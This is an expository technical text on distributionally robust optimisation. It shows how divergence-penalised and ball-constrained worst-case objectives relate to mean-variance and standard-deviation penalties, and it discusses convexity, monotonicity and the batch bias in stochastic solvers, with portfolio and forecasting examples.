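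In the penalised problem, an opponent may choose any distribution $Q$ but incurs a penalty of $1/\delta$ for each unit of divergence from the nominal distribution $P$. When $\delta$ is close to zero, the problem is close to ordinary optimisation under $P$, and a larger $\delta$ makes the decision more cautious. The ball problem replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the divergence.

### The variance comes from a price on divergence

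For the χ²-divergence the solution takes a few lines. Write the likelihood ratio as $1+h$, where $h$ averages to zero under $P$. The opponent's choice raises the expected loss by $E_P[h(\ell-E_P[\ell])]$ and costs $E_P[h^2]/(2\delta)$. Taking each outcome separately, the gain minus the cost is largest at

$$h=\delta\,(\ell-E_P[\ell]),$$

and this $h$ does average to zero, as it must. It raises the expected loss by $\delta\,\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell]$ and costs half of that, so

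$$\sup_Q\left\{E_Q[\ell]-\frac1\delta D_{\chi^2}(Q\,\|\,P)\right\}=E_P[\ell]+\frac\delta2\,\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell].$$

The equation is exact as long as no likelihood ratio is negative, which requires $\delta$ times the gap between the mean loss and the smallest loss to be at most 1. For the five losses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with mean 4 and variance 10, this holds for any $\delta$ up to 1/3. At $\delta=0.1$ the worst-case weights are the same as for the χ² ball of radius 0.05, and they raise the expected loss from 4 to 5. Subtracting the divergence penalty of $0.05/0.1=0.5$ gives a penalised value of 4.5.

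For other divergences one can use the conjugate $\varphi^*$, which turns the maximisation over distributions into a minimisation over one number:

$$\sup_Q\left\{E_Q[\ell]-\frac1\delta D_\varphi(Q\,\|\,P)\right\}=\min_c\left\{c+\frac1\delta E_P\big[\varphi^*(\delta(\ell-c))\big]\right\}.$$

*General risk measures for robust machine learning* (2019) lists the conjugates of the common divergences. For $(t-1)^2$, which is twice the χ² function used here, the conjugate is $s+s^2/4$ down to $s=-2$ and constant below that. Halving the function changes the conjugate to $s+s^2/2$ down to $s=-1$. With this quadratic, the right-hand side reduces to $E_P[\ell]+\frac\delta2E_P[(\ell-c)^2]$, which is smallest when $c$ is the mean, so the second term is again a multiple of the variance. The flat part of the conjugate applies to outcomes whose weight has fallen to zero. For KL, the conjugate is $e^s-1$,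 and minimising over $c$ gives the entropic formula again, $\frac1\delta\log E_P[e^{\delta\ell}]$.

Every twice continuously differentiable $\varphi$ with $\varphi''(1)>0$ has a conjugate close to $s+s^2/(2\varphi''(1))$ near zero. For a finite sample, therefore,

$$\sup_Q\left\{E_Q[\ell]-\frac1\delta D_\varphi(Q\,\|\,\hat P_n)\right\}=E_{\hat P_n}[\ell]+\frac{\delta}{2\varphi''(1)}\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_n}[\ell]+o(\delta).$$

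Gotoh, Kim and Lim showed in *Robust empirical optimization is almost the same as mean–variance optimization* that, for small $\delta$, the penalised robust objective is approximately the mean loss plus a multiple of the variance. When $\varphi''(1)=1$, this approximation is Markowitz's objective with $\lambda=\delta/2$. In the five-loss sample at $\delta=0.1$, the robust objective with a KL penalty is 4.56, and the mean-variance formula gives 4.5.

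The expected loss under the opponent's distribution, before deducting the charge, exceeds the mean by $\delta$ times the variance. Gotoh and colleagues give this figure in an appendix to their 2026 paper on robustness measures. Anyone who solves the charged problem and then reports the expected loss under the worst distribution will therefore report twice the penalty that was minimised. In the sample above, they would report a loss of 5 instead of 4.5.

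### Converting a radius into a price

A penalty on the divergence leads to the variance and a limit on it leads to the standard deviation, because a limit gives every decision the same radius, while under a penalty the radius depends on the decision. Under the penalty, the opponent's divergence from $P$ is the average of $h^2/2$, which is $\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell]/2$, so a decision with more variable losses faces a larger deviation from $P$.

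The two penalties are linked by an identity. For any variance $V>0$,

$$\sqrt{2rV}=\min_{\delta>0}\left\{\frac{\delta V}{2}+\frac r\delta\right\}.$$

The product of the two terms in the braces is $rV/2$ for every $\delta$, so their sum is at least $2\sqrt{rV/2}=\sqrt{2rV}$. The sum reaches this bound when the two terms are equal, at $\delta=\sqrt{2r/V}$.

Now let $x^*$ minimise the standard-deviation objective $m(x)+\sqrt{2rV(x)}$, where $m$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the loss, and suppose that $V(x^*)>0$. Put $\delta^*=\sqrt{2r/V(x^*)}$. For any other decision $x$,

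$$m(x)+\frac{\delta^*}2V(x)+\frac r{\delta^*}\;\ge\; m(x)+\sqrt{2rV(x)}\;\ge\; m(x^*)+\sqrt{2rV(x^*)}\;=\;m(x^*)+\frac{\delta^*}2V(x^*)+\frac r{\delta^*}.$$

Cancelling $r/\delta^*$ from both ends shows that $x^*$ also minimises the variance objective with $\delta=\delta^*$. The argument doesn't need convexity, but it needs the variance at $x^*$ to be positive. The investor choosing between a share fund and a deposit puts everything in the deposit when $k=\sqrt{2r}$ is above 0.1. With the variance objective, the same investor puts a fraction $1/(100\delta)$ in the fund (or everything, if that is more than 1), which is positive for every finite $\delta$.

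The converse can fail. Suppose we must choose one of three indivisible projects. The first has a certain loss of 0, the second has a mean loss of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the third has a mean loss of −4 and a standard deviation of 2. At $\delta=2$ the variance objective is the mean plus the variance, which gives 0, −0.5 and 0, so the second project is best. With a standard-deviation penalty, the second project is better than the first only if $k$ is below 1.5, and better than the third only if $k$ is above 2.5, so no $k$ makes it the best choice.

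The converse holds if the set of decisions is convex and the loss is linear in the decision. The standard deviation is then a convex function of the decision, so a minimiser of the variance objective with standard deviation $\sigma^*>0$ also minimises the standard-deviation objective with $k=\delta\sigma^*$. (If another decision did better on that objective, a small step towards it would also lower the variance objective.) The standard-deviation objective may have other minimisers. For the investor with one fund and a deposit, every mixture minimises it at $k=0.1$, but only one minimises the variance objective.

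The same conversion works exactly for the robust problems themselves. Duchi and colleagues use a duality result that says the worst case over a ball of radius $r$ equals the minimum over $\delta$ of the penalised worst-case value plus $r/\delta$. If a decision solves the ball problem and its minimum is attained at a positive, finite $\delta$, then it also solves the penalised problem at that $\delta$.

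So the radius acts like a setting for risk aversion. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-Robust Chance Constraint* (Ma, Leung and colleagues, 2019) shows that robust problems with general φ-divergences are asymptotically equivalent to mean-deviation problems, with the radius controlling the decision-maker's preference for risk. In practice, the matching $\delta$ is known only after solving the problem, because it depends on the variance at the solution. It also has units, while $r$ has none, so an investor who switches from writing returns as percentages to fractions must make $\delta$ a hundred times larger but leave $r$ unchanged.

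### Two funds

Portfolio choice is the simplest case because the loss is linear in the holdings. Let $x$ be the holdings and $\xi$ the returns, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The loss is $-x^\top\xi$, which has mean $-\mu^\top x$ and variance $x^\top\Sigma x$. *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (Hu, 2026) gives the usual versions of Markowitz's problem: minimise the variance subject to a floor on the expected return, maximise the expected return subject to a cap on the variance, or minimise a weighted sum of the variance and the negative expected return. The charged problem gives the weighted-sum version.

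Duchi and colleagues compare the ball problem with a Markowitz objective that subtracts $\sqrt{(\rho/n)\,x^\top\Sigma_n x}$ from the average return, where $\Sigma_n$ is the sample covariance matrix. The difference between the two is of smaller order than $1/\sqrt n$. By the argument above, their standard-deviation objective and the variance objective give the same set of portfolios, apart from ties and riskless holdings. In their simulation with 20 assets, the Markowitz objective gave a somewhat conservative estimate of the best achievable value.

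For a case small enough to check by hand, suppose fund A returns −4 or 16 per cent with even odds and fund B returns −2 or 8 per cent, independently. Four combinations are then equally likely. With a share $x$ in A and the rest in B, the mean return is $3+3x$ and the variance is $100x^2+25(1-x)^2$. Optimising the mean alone puts everything in A. Minimising $-3-3x$ plus $\delta/2$ times the variance gives

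$$x=0.2+\frac{0.024}{\delta},$$

or $x=1$ if that is smaller.

| Price parameter $\delta$ | Matching radius $r$ | Share in A, χ² charge | Share in A, KL charge | Mean return (χ²) | Variance (χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.045 | 100% | 100% | 6.0 | 100 |
| 0.06 | 0.072 | 60% | 62% | 4.8 | 40 |
| 0.08 | 0.100 | 50% | 52% | 4.5 | 31.25 |
| 0.12 | 0.180 | 40% | 42% | 4.2 | 25 |

The χ² column gives the exact solution to both the robust problem and the Markowitz problem. At $\delta=0.08$ the opponent raises the probability that both funds do badly from 0.25 to 0.40 and lowers the probability that both do well to 0.10. This reduces the expected return of the half-and-half portfolio from 4.5 to 2. The penalty for changing the probabilities adds back 1.25, which gives 3.25, the same as the Markowitz value $4.5-0.04\times31.25$. The KL answers differ by about two percentage points because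 KL also depends on the shape of the return distribution beyond its variance.

For the χ² charge, the two problems agree until $\delta$ reaches about 0.147, where the weight on the best combination reaches zero. As $\delta$ grows further, the Markowitz investor moves towards the portfolio with the lowest variance, which still has 20 per cent in A. The robust investor eventually considers only the worst combination, in which both funds fall, and holds only B because it falls less.

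Duchi and colleagues point out a difference of this kind. The Markowitz objective penalises upward as well as downward deviations, they write, and the robust problem penalises only downside risk. That is right in general but it does not apply to any row of the table. While the χ² formula is exact, the two objectives are the same number, so an unusually good year counts as spread in both. They separate only when the robust problem has stopped giving any weight to some good outcomes. (The next section takes up what this does to the ranking of portfolios when one is better in every outcome.)

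### Gaussian returns, exponential utility and distrust of the model

With a KL charge, the match with Markowitz is exact at every $\delta$ if the nominal distribution of returns is Gaussian. For returns with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the entropic formula gives

$$\frac1\delta\log E_P\big[e^{-\delta x^\top\xi}\big]=-\mu^\top x+\frac\delta2\,x^\top\Sigma x.$$

The opponent's distribution is also Gaussian, with the same covariance matrix but with mean $\mu-\delta\Sigma x$. Each asset's expected return is therefore lower by $\delta$ times that asset's covariance with the portfolio. This raises the expected loss by $\delta\,x^\top\Sigma x$, and the penalty offsets half of the increase.

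Minimising $\frac1\delta\log E_P[e^{\delta\ell}]$ is the same as minimising $E_P[e^{\delta\ell}]$, since the logarithm is increasing. In terms of returns, this means maximising the expected value of $-e^{-\delta x^\top\xi}$, the exponential utility function with risk aversion $\delta$. This equivalence holds for any nominal distribution. So an investor who trusts the model and has exponential utility chooses the same portfolio as a risk-neutral investor who fears that the model is wrong. If returns are Gaussian, a Markowitz investor with $\lambda=\delta/2$ also chooses that portfolio.

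With sample data, KL-robust optimisation matches the mean-variance problem only approximately, because an empirical distribution is never Gaussian. Heavy tails make the KL worst case infinite, so Ma and colleagues extend the expansion to divergences that work for distributions such as the Student t and the lognormal.

Economists know the KL charge as "multiplier preferences". Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into economics from robust control, a branch of engineering concerned with steering systems whose equations are only roughly right. Their decision-maker has one model, regards it as an approximation, and ranks plans by

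$$\min_Q\big\{E_Q[u]+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big\},$$

where $u$ is utility and $\theta=1/\delta$. The name comes from the role of $\theta$ as the Lagrange multiplier on a limit to the divergence, which is the link between the ball and charged problems again.

Because $u$ may be curved, the relevant variance is that of utility, which may not move with the variance of money. Gotoh and colleagues use exponential utility of the monthly returns on ten industry portfolios as the reward in their portfolio test. Their robust investor trades off mean utility against its variance, in addition to the risk aversion already in the utility function.

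Even when the choices are the same, whether we interpret $\delta$ as risk aversion or distrust affects how we set it. Risk aversion is a taste, with no obvious reason to change when more data arrive, but distrust of an estimate should shrink as the estimate improves. With a ball of radius $\rho/n$, the matching value is $\delta=\sqrt{2\rho/(nV)}$, so a hundred times as much data makes $\delta$ about ten times smaller. A Markowitz investor with a fixed $\lambda$ stays equally cautious however much data there is.

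### A little robustness is cheap in the mean

Suppose the loss is smooth and strictly convex in a single decision variable $x$, and that the ERM decision $x_0$ is not at the edge of the allowed range. Then $m'(x_0)=0$. The minimiser of $m+\frac\delta2V$ satisfies $m'(x)+\frac\delta2V'(x)=0$, and expanding around $x_0$ gives

$$x(\delta)-x_0\approx-\frac{\delta\,V'(x_0)}{2\,m''(x_0)}.$$

The mean loss is flat at $x_0$, so a move of order $\delta$ raises it only by order $\delta^2$. The variance is generally not flat there, and it falls by order $\delta$:

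$$m(x(\delta))-m(x_0)\approx\frac{\delta^2V'(x_0)^2}{8\,m''(x_0)},\qquad V(x_0)-V(x(\delta))\approx\frac{\delta\,V'(x_0)^2}{2\,m''(x_0)}.$$

The mean loss thus rises by about $\delta/4$ per unit of variance removed. Any move away from $x_0$ must raise the in-sample mean, because $x_0$ is the ERM solution, which minimises it.

Suppose the observations of $\xi$ are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and we forecast the next one with a single number $x$, using the squared error $(x-\xi)^2$ as the loss. ERM forecasts the average, 4, with a mean loss of 10 and a loss variance of 178.8. Robust optimisation with a χ² penalty and $\delta=0.01$ forecasts 4.3, which is closer to 10, the observation with the largest loss. The mean loss rises by 0.9 per cent, to 10.09, and the variance falls by 22 per cent, to 139.2. Halving $\delta$ gives a forecast of about 4.16, which raises the mean loss by less than a third as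 much but keeps more than half of the variance reduction.

With several decision variables, the first-order shift is $-\delta H^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(\nabla\ell,\ell)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the mean loss and $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss in the decision. For a general divergence, one divides this shift by $\varphi''(1)$. Gotoh and colleagues derive the shift for the robust decision in their calibration paper, and the mean-variance decision has the same one. The two decisions therefore agree up to an error of smaller order than $\delta$, as do the two objective values. Gotoh and colleagues also find the same pattern on new data, apart from an extra change in the mean of order $\delta/n$, which can be positive or negative.

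The derivation fails for the two funds. Their loss is linear, so the ERM portfolio is at the edge of the feasible set, where the mean loss has a nonzero slope. Up to $\delta=0.03$ the robust investor holds the ERM portfolio, so the variance does not fall. As $\delta$ rises from 0.03 to 0.06, the variance falls from 100 to 40, but the mean return also falls from 6 to 4.8, which is not negligible.

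### Making the mean-variance objective itself robust

So far the variance has been a by-product: the decision-maker cares about the expected loss, and worry about the distribution produces the penalty. A different problem starts with someone who already dislikes variance and also doubts the distribution:

$$\min_x\;\sup_{D_\varphi(Q\|P)\le r}\big\{E_Q[\ell]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_Q[\ell]\big\}.$$

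The worst-case variance is harder to compute than the worst-case mean because the variance is not linear in the probabilities. The standard approach is to write the variance as $\min_c E_Q[(\ell-c)^2]$, which is linear in the probabilities once $c$ is fixed, and then swap the minimum over $c$ with the supremum over $Q$. However, the textbook theorems that permit this swap need strong assumptions, such as a cost that is bounded above. Birrell (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Variance Minimization*, proves the result under weaker conditions by a different method. For a fixed decision, the search over all distributions in the ball becomes a convex minimisation over three real variables, or two for KL.

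Hu applies the same method to a portfolio problem that minimises the worst-case variance subject to a floor on the worst-case expected return. Hu uses KL, χ² and Wasserstein sets, and the Wasserstein sets lead to a penalty on the size of the holdings. Different distributions may give the highest variance and the lowest expected return, so the investor may be guarding against two worst cases that can't occur together. The tail conditions are also stricter than before. A χ² set requires finite fourth moments, and a KL set requires a finite exponential moment of the squared return. A distribution with exponential tails fails the KL condition, so its worst-case variance is infinite for every positive radius.

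To first order, the robust mean-variance objective is

$$E_P[\ell]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell]+\sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}_P\big[\ell+\lambda(\ell-E_P[\ell])^2\big]},$$

which follows from applying the small-ball expansion to $\ell+\lambda(\ell-c)^2$ with $c$ at the mean. The last term depends on the third and fourth moments of the loss, because those determine how far a small change in the probabilities can move the variance. Hu finds that the sampling error of the ordinary mean-variance optimum depends on the first four moments too.

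In the five-loss sample, the mean-variance objective with $\lambda=0.05$ is 4.5, and the worst-case mean over a χ² ball of radius 0.05 is 5. The worst case of the mean-variance objective over that ball is about 5.64. That extra caution makes sense for an investor who would dislike the variance even if the distribution were known. An investor who added the variance term only to protect against estimation error would be protecting against it twice by making the whole objective robust.

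## Why solve the robust problem instead of penalising the standard deviation directly?

For a small uncertainty set, the robust objective and the standard-deviation-penalised objective have nearly the same value. The penalised objective looks easier to work with because it needs only an average and a standard deviation, whereas the robust problem maximises over $n$ weights inside the minimisation over decisions. Any reason to do this extra work must therefore come from cases where the two objectives differ.

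With $k=\sqrt{2r}$, the mean plus $k$ standard deviations equals the weighted sum of the losses under the straight-line weights derived earlier, $w_i=\frac1n\big[1+k(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/s\big]$, even if some of them are negative. The χ² worst case allows only nonnegative weights, so the two objectives differ once some $w_i$ falls below zero. The weight $w_i$ is also the derivative of the penalised objective with respect to $\ell_i$, so when it is negative, reducing the loss on observation $i$ makes the objective worse. As a result, the penalised objective can be non-convex even when the losses are convex, and minimising it can select an option that is never better than the alternative.

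### Convexity

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a method that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at a worse one. If the loss is convex in the decision, so is its expected value under any fixed distribution, because an expected value is an average with non-negative weights. The robust objective is the largest of these expected values over the uncertainty set, and the largest of a family of convex functions is convex. The robust objective is therefore convex for every radius and every kind of uncertainty set.

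Duchi and Namkoong show with a small example that the standard deviation lacks this property. In the example, $\xi$ is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the loss is the absolute error $|x-\xi|$ of a forecast $x$.

| Forecast $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

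The standard deviation is flat beyond $x=2$ because moving the forecast further out adds the same amount to all five errors. A convex function that is flat at both ends must be constant, so the standard deviation isn't convex. It also has two minima, at ±0.25, with a bump between them.

Adding the mean can hide the non-convexity. In this example, the mean plus $k$ standard deviations is convex up to $k\approx0.62$. Above that value the bump at zero reappears, and at $k=1$ the best forecasts are ±0.1, although the distribution is symmetric about zero. The bump reappears because, for a forecast of 0, the weight on the observation $\xi=0$ becomes negative. The error on that observation, $|x|$, is V-shaped, and a negative weight turns the V upside down. In general, if no decision produces a negative weight, the penalised objective equals the robust one, so it is also convex.

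With one variable we can plot the function and see the bump, but with many variables the problem can become intractable. Ahmed (2004), in *Mean-risk objectives in stochastic programming*, studied a basic planning problem in which one chooses quantities $x_j$ now and later pays for every unit by which each exceeds or falls short of a random demand $\xi_j$. He proved that minimising the mean cost plus $\lambda$ times its variance is NP-hard for every $\lambda>0$. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve all such problems in time polynomial in their size.

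Ahmed's proof also uses the absolute error. Each $\xi_j$ is 0 with probability ½ and $\pm(3+1/\lambda)$ with probability ¼ each. For $\lambda=1$, a quantity $x_j$ between −1 and 1 contributes $5.25+0.75(|x_j|-1)^2$ to the objective, which is lowest at −1 and 1 and highest at 0. If the quantities must also satisfy linear constraints, the minimum is 5.25 per quantity only if some list of −1s and 1s satisfies them, and deciding whether such a list exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

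The robust problem with a χ² charge is convex here, but solving it does not solve Ahmed's problem. For a single unconstrained quantity, the robust objective is convex and symmetric about 0, so 0 is a minimiser. The mean-variance objective, however, is worse at 0 than at any other quantity from −1 to 1. The robust problem is tractable, and it agrees with the penalised problem wherever no weight is negative.

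One can check afterwards whether the two agree where it matters. Let $R(x)$ be the χ² worst case, $V(x)$ the mean plus $k$ standard deviations, and $x_R$ a minimiser of $R$. $V$ is never below $R$. If all the weights at $x_R$ are non-negative, the two are equal there, so for every other decision

$$V(x)\ge R(x)\ge R(x_R)=V(x_R).$$

The robust decision is then a global minimiser of the penalised objective, even if that objective is not convex. Shida and Ito (2025), in *Explicit Reformulation of Discrete Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, prove a version of this for any nominal distribution on finitely many outcomes. If the check fails, the minimum of $V$ still lies between $R(x_R)$ and $V(x_R)$. In the forecasting example at $k=1$, $x_R$ is 0, the bounds are 1.89 and 1.95, and the minimum of $V$ is 1.94.

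For some problems convexity gives no reason to prefer the robust form. If the loss is linear in the decision, as in portfolio choice, its standard deviation is already convex, and its variance is a convex quadratic that, as Ahmed points out, standard software minimises very efficiently. The direct penalty is also simpler for these problems, since with 20 assets it needs 20 means and 210 variances and covariances, however many years of data the investor has. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so neither objective is convex. The convexity argument applies to losses that are convex but not linear, such as stock-holding costs and the usual losses in regression and logistic classification.

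### Options that are never worse

Suppose option A always costs 10, while option B costs 10 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise. B has a mean of 9.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.995, so with a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations it scores about 10.10. A scores 10 and therefore ranks ahead of B, even though B never costs more and sometimes costs less. The straight-line weight on B's zero-cost outcome is about −0.01, so raising that cost to 10 would improve B's score.

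At the matching radius, $r=0.02$, the robust value of B is exactly 10, because shifting all the probability to the cost of 10 requires a χ²-divergence of only about 0.005, and no distribution can make the expected cost higher than 10. The robust objective therefore gives A and B the same value. Every worst-case expected loss is monotone, meaning that an option whose loss is never larger never scores worse. Such an option has a mean loss that is no larger under each distribution in the set, so its worst-case mean is no larger either.

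A tie is weak protection, though the decision-maker can break it by choosing the option with the lower ordinary mean. The penalty also leads to the wrong choice only when it is fairly large, since B has the lower value under both objectives when $k$ is below about 0.1.

Markowitz's objective has the same flaw, and economists have repaired it. In *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009) proposed preferences that match mean-variance preferences wherever those are monotone and are the best monotone approximation to them elsewhere. In terms of losses, this is the previous section's objective with a χ² penalty of $1/\delta$ per unit of divergence and no negative weights allowed. Its value is the mean-variance score of a modified loss, in which every loss below a floor is raised to that floor, and the floor lies $1/\delta$ below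 the mean of the modified loss. In effect, the decision-maker still dislikes variance but can discard part of an unusually good outcome.

For B at $\delta=0.5$, the ordinary mean-variance score is 10.15, so Markowitz's objective also chooses A. The monotone version has a floor of 7.98 and a score of 9.99, so it chooses B. But it still gives the same score to options that differ only below the floor. For example, an option C that costs 10 with probability 0.99 and 5 otherwise also scores 9.99, although B is strictly better. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) criticises the monotone preferences because such ties can make portfolio decisions inconsistent, and proposes a broader class that is strictly monotone. The KL-charged objective also separates B from C, but only slightly, with scores of 9.980 and 9.982 at $\delta=0.5$.

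Monotonicity is one of the four conditions that define a coherent risk measure, a concept that Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath introduced in 1999. The other three are that adding a constant to every loss raises the measure by that constant, that multiplying every loss by a positive factor multiplies the measure by the same factor, and that the measure of two combined losses is never more than the sum of their measures. The worst-case expected loss over a fixed set of distributions satisfies all four. Conversely, under mild technical conditions, every coherent risk measure is the worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions. The mean plus $k$ standard deviations violates only monotonicity. The χ²-charged and KL-charged objectives are monotone but violate the scaling condition, because doubling every loss can more than double the objective.

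Coherence also explains the link with convexity. Ahmed uses the known result that a convex, monotone risk measure preserves the convexity of the loss, and he traces the trouble with variance to its lack of monotonicity. He also gives penalties that avoid the problem without an uncertainty set. One is the absolute semideviation, the average amount by which the loss exceeds its mean, counting zero when it is below. Adding it to the mean with a weight of at most 1 gives a monotone objective that preserves convexity. With a weight of 1, B scores 9.999 and beats A. A direct penalty other than the standard deviation can therefore avoid the dominance problem.

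### Solving the robust problem

For a given decision, the worst-case weights are quick to compute. With a χ² ball, one sorts the losses and searches for the cut-off below which they get no weight. For the losses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 at $r=1$, dropping only the loss of 1 would give the loss of 2 a weight of −0.01, so both get zero weight. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) gives a running time of order $n\log n$ for this procedure. For KL, a one-dimensional search finds the exponential weights.

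Duality can remove the inner maximisation altogether. Shida and Ito write the χ² problem as

$$\min_{x,\;c,\;\lambda>0}\;\; c+\lambda(k^2-1)+\lambda\,E_P\!\left[\max\!\left\{0,\;1+\frac{\ell(x,\xi)-c}{2\lambda}\right\}^2\right].$$

This is an ordinary minimisation with two extra numbers, $c$ and $\lambda$. If the loss is convex and continuously differentiable in $x$, so is the whole objective, and standard solvers apply. (When the worst case puts all its weight on the largest loss, the best $\lambda$ is zero, and the formula holds only as a limit.)

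Large data sets need a different approach, because evaluating every loss at each step is expensive. The gradient of the robust objective is

$$\nabla R(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^*\,\nabla_x\ell(x,\xi_i),$$

where $q^*$ are the worst-case weights at $x$. We can treat the weights as fixed when differentiating, because they already maximise the expected loss. Each step is therefore an ordinary gradient step on reweighted examples. The difficulty is that the weights depend on all $n$ losses. In ERM one can use a small random batch of examples at each step, because the batch's average gradient is correct on average. Worst-case weights computed from a batch do not have this property.

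With a batch of one example, the only possible weight is 1, so the method minimises the ordinary average loss whatever the radius. For the five losses at $r=0.05$, the true worst case is 5. The batch worst case, averaged over random batches drawn with replacement, is 4 for batches of one and about 4.51 for batches of two. Small batches therefore make the decision less cautious than intended, and taking more steps does not remove the error.

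A direct standard-deviation penalty has the same bias, and for batches of two it gives the same 4.51. A variance penalty has no such bias, because the sample variance of a batch of $m$, with divisor $m-1$, equals the true variance on average.

Levy and colleagues bound the bias for bounded losses. With batches of size $m$, the bound falls roughly as $1/\sqrt m$ for a χ² ball and as $1/m$ for a χ² charge. To test the effect of the bias in practice, they trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained neural networks, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a set of 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones. Batches larger than 10 left little bias, except with the χ² ball on the digits. To come within 2 per cent of the best objective value, full-sample steps needed 27 to 36 times as much work as batches of 50 to 5,000 on ImageNet, and 9 to 16 times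 as much on the digits. With the χ² charge on ImageNet, full-sample steps took 380 minutes to get that close, and batches of 5,000 took 16.5 minutes.

They also tested a multilevel Monte Carlo estimator, which usually draws a small batch and occasionally a much larger one, whose correction gets extra weight. On average, its gradient matches that of a large batch, with far less computation. For the χ² penalty, its theoretical running time is optimal up to logarithmic factors, but in the experiments it was slower than plain batches because its gradients were noisier.

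The standard-deviation formula concerns a much smaller radius, of order $1/n$, where solving the robust problem takes less computation. According to Levy and colleagues, an earlier method by Namkoong and Duchi, which updates the decision and the weights together, needs on the order of $(1+\rho)/\epsilon^2$ gradient evaluations to reach accuracy $\epsilon$ with a radius of $\rho/n$. For moderate $\rho$, that is the same order as ERM. Namkoong and Duchi also tried stochastic gradient steps on the dual problem, but these failed to converge. The dual objective divides by $\lambda$, so its gradients can become very large when $\lambda$ is small.

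The divergence also affects how many observations are needed to estimate the worst-case expectation. Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with $\phi$-divergences*, studies the number that is enough to estimate it to within $\epsilon$ for a bounded loss and a fixed radius $r$, whatever the nominal distribution. For χ² this number grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, as it does for an ordinary mean. For KL, Li's bound implies that it can grow exponentially in $r/\epsilon$, because a KL ball can make an extremely rare outcome likely enough to matter. For total variation, the Hellinger distance and KL with its arguments swapped, no number is enough for every distribution. Balls in these divergences can raise an outcome's probability to a fixed level however small its original probability $p$ was, but a sample of fewer than $1/(2p)$ observations misses the outcome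 at least half the time. This favours χ² for methods that use small batches.

Since 2020, researchers have removed the batch bias for some convex problems. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2023) presents Prospect, which has a single learning rate to tune and could converge two to three times faster than standard stochastic methods in the paper's tests. *DRAGO* (Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui, 2024) keeps tables of past losses, weights and gradients, updates one block of the tables at each step, and uses them to correct the current estimate. For smooth convex losses with a penalty on divergence and a squared-norm penalty on the decision, its error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

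These tables are impractical for neural networks because they store one gradient per example, and a gradient can have millions of entries. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*. They also doubt that exact worst-case weights are useful early in training, when a high loss may only mean that the network has not yet learned the example. Their method, ALSO, updates these weights gradually, can give one weight to a whole group of examples, and updates the network's parameters with steps like those of Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks. They prove that ALSO converges for smooth non-convex losses. Smoothness is a restrictive assumption, since *Differentially Private Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that robust objectives with φ-divergences may satisfy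 only a weaker, generalised form of it.

For a neural network, a variance penalty is simpler than any of these methods, and its batch estimates are unbiased. However, the penalised objective is not monotone in the losses. If an example's loss is far enough below the average, its weight in the gradient is negative, and the training step pushes that loss up. Robust weights are never negative, so the lowest weight such an example can get is zero.

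## What does a Wasserstein set penalise?

Unlike a χ² or KL ball, a Wasserstein ball around a sample also contains distributions in which the observations have moved. If the ball is small, its worst-case expected loss is roughly the mean loss plus the radius times the typical rate at which the loss changes with the data $\xi$ for a fixed decision $x$. This penalty equals a multiple of the standard deviation if the loss is linear and we measure distance in a particular way, but in general the two can be very different.

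### Moving each observation uphill

Each distribution in an order-$p$ ball of radius $r$ around $P$ is the distribution of $\xi+\Delta$, where $\xi$ follows $P$ and the displacement $\Delta$ satisfies $E\|\Delta\|^p\le r^p$. The norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures the distance between data points. A small displacement changes the loss by about $\nabla\ell^\top\Delta$, where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient in $\xi$. The largest possible increase per unit of distance is the dual norm of the gradient,

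$$\|g\|_*=\max\{g^\top z:\|z\|\le1\}.$$

The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If distance is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

The average increase in the loss is therefore at most $E[\|\nabla\ell\|_*\|\Delta\|]$. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, bounds this by $r\,(E\|\nabla\ell\|_*^q)^{1/q}$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. Equality holds when every observation moves in its steepest direction by a distance proportional to $\|\nabla\ell\|_*^{q-1}$. For $p>1$, then,

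$$\sup_{W_p(Q,P)\le r}E_Q[\ell]=E_P[\ell]+r\,\big(E_P\|\nabla\ell\|_*^q\big)^{1/q}+o(r).$$

The penalty is proportional to $r$, not to $\sqrt r$ as for a divergence ball, because the Wasserstein radius is already a distance.

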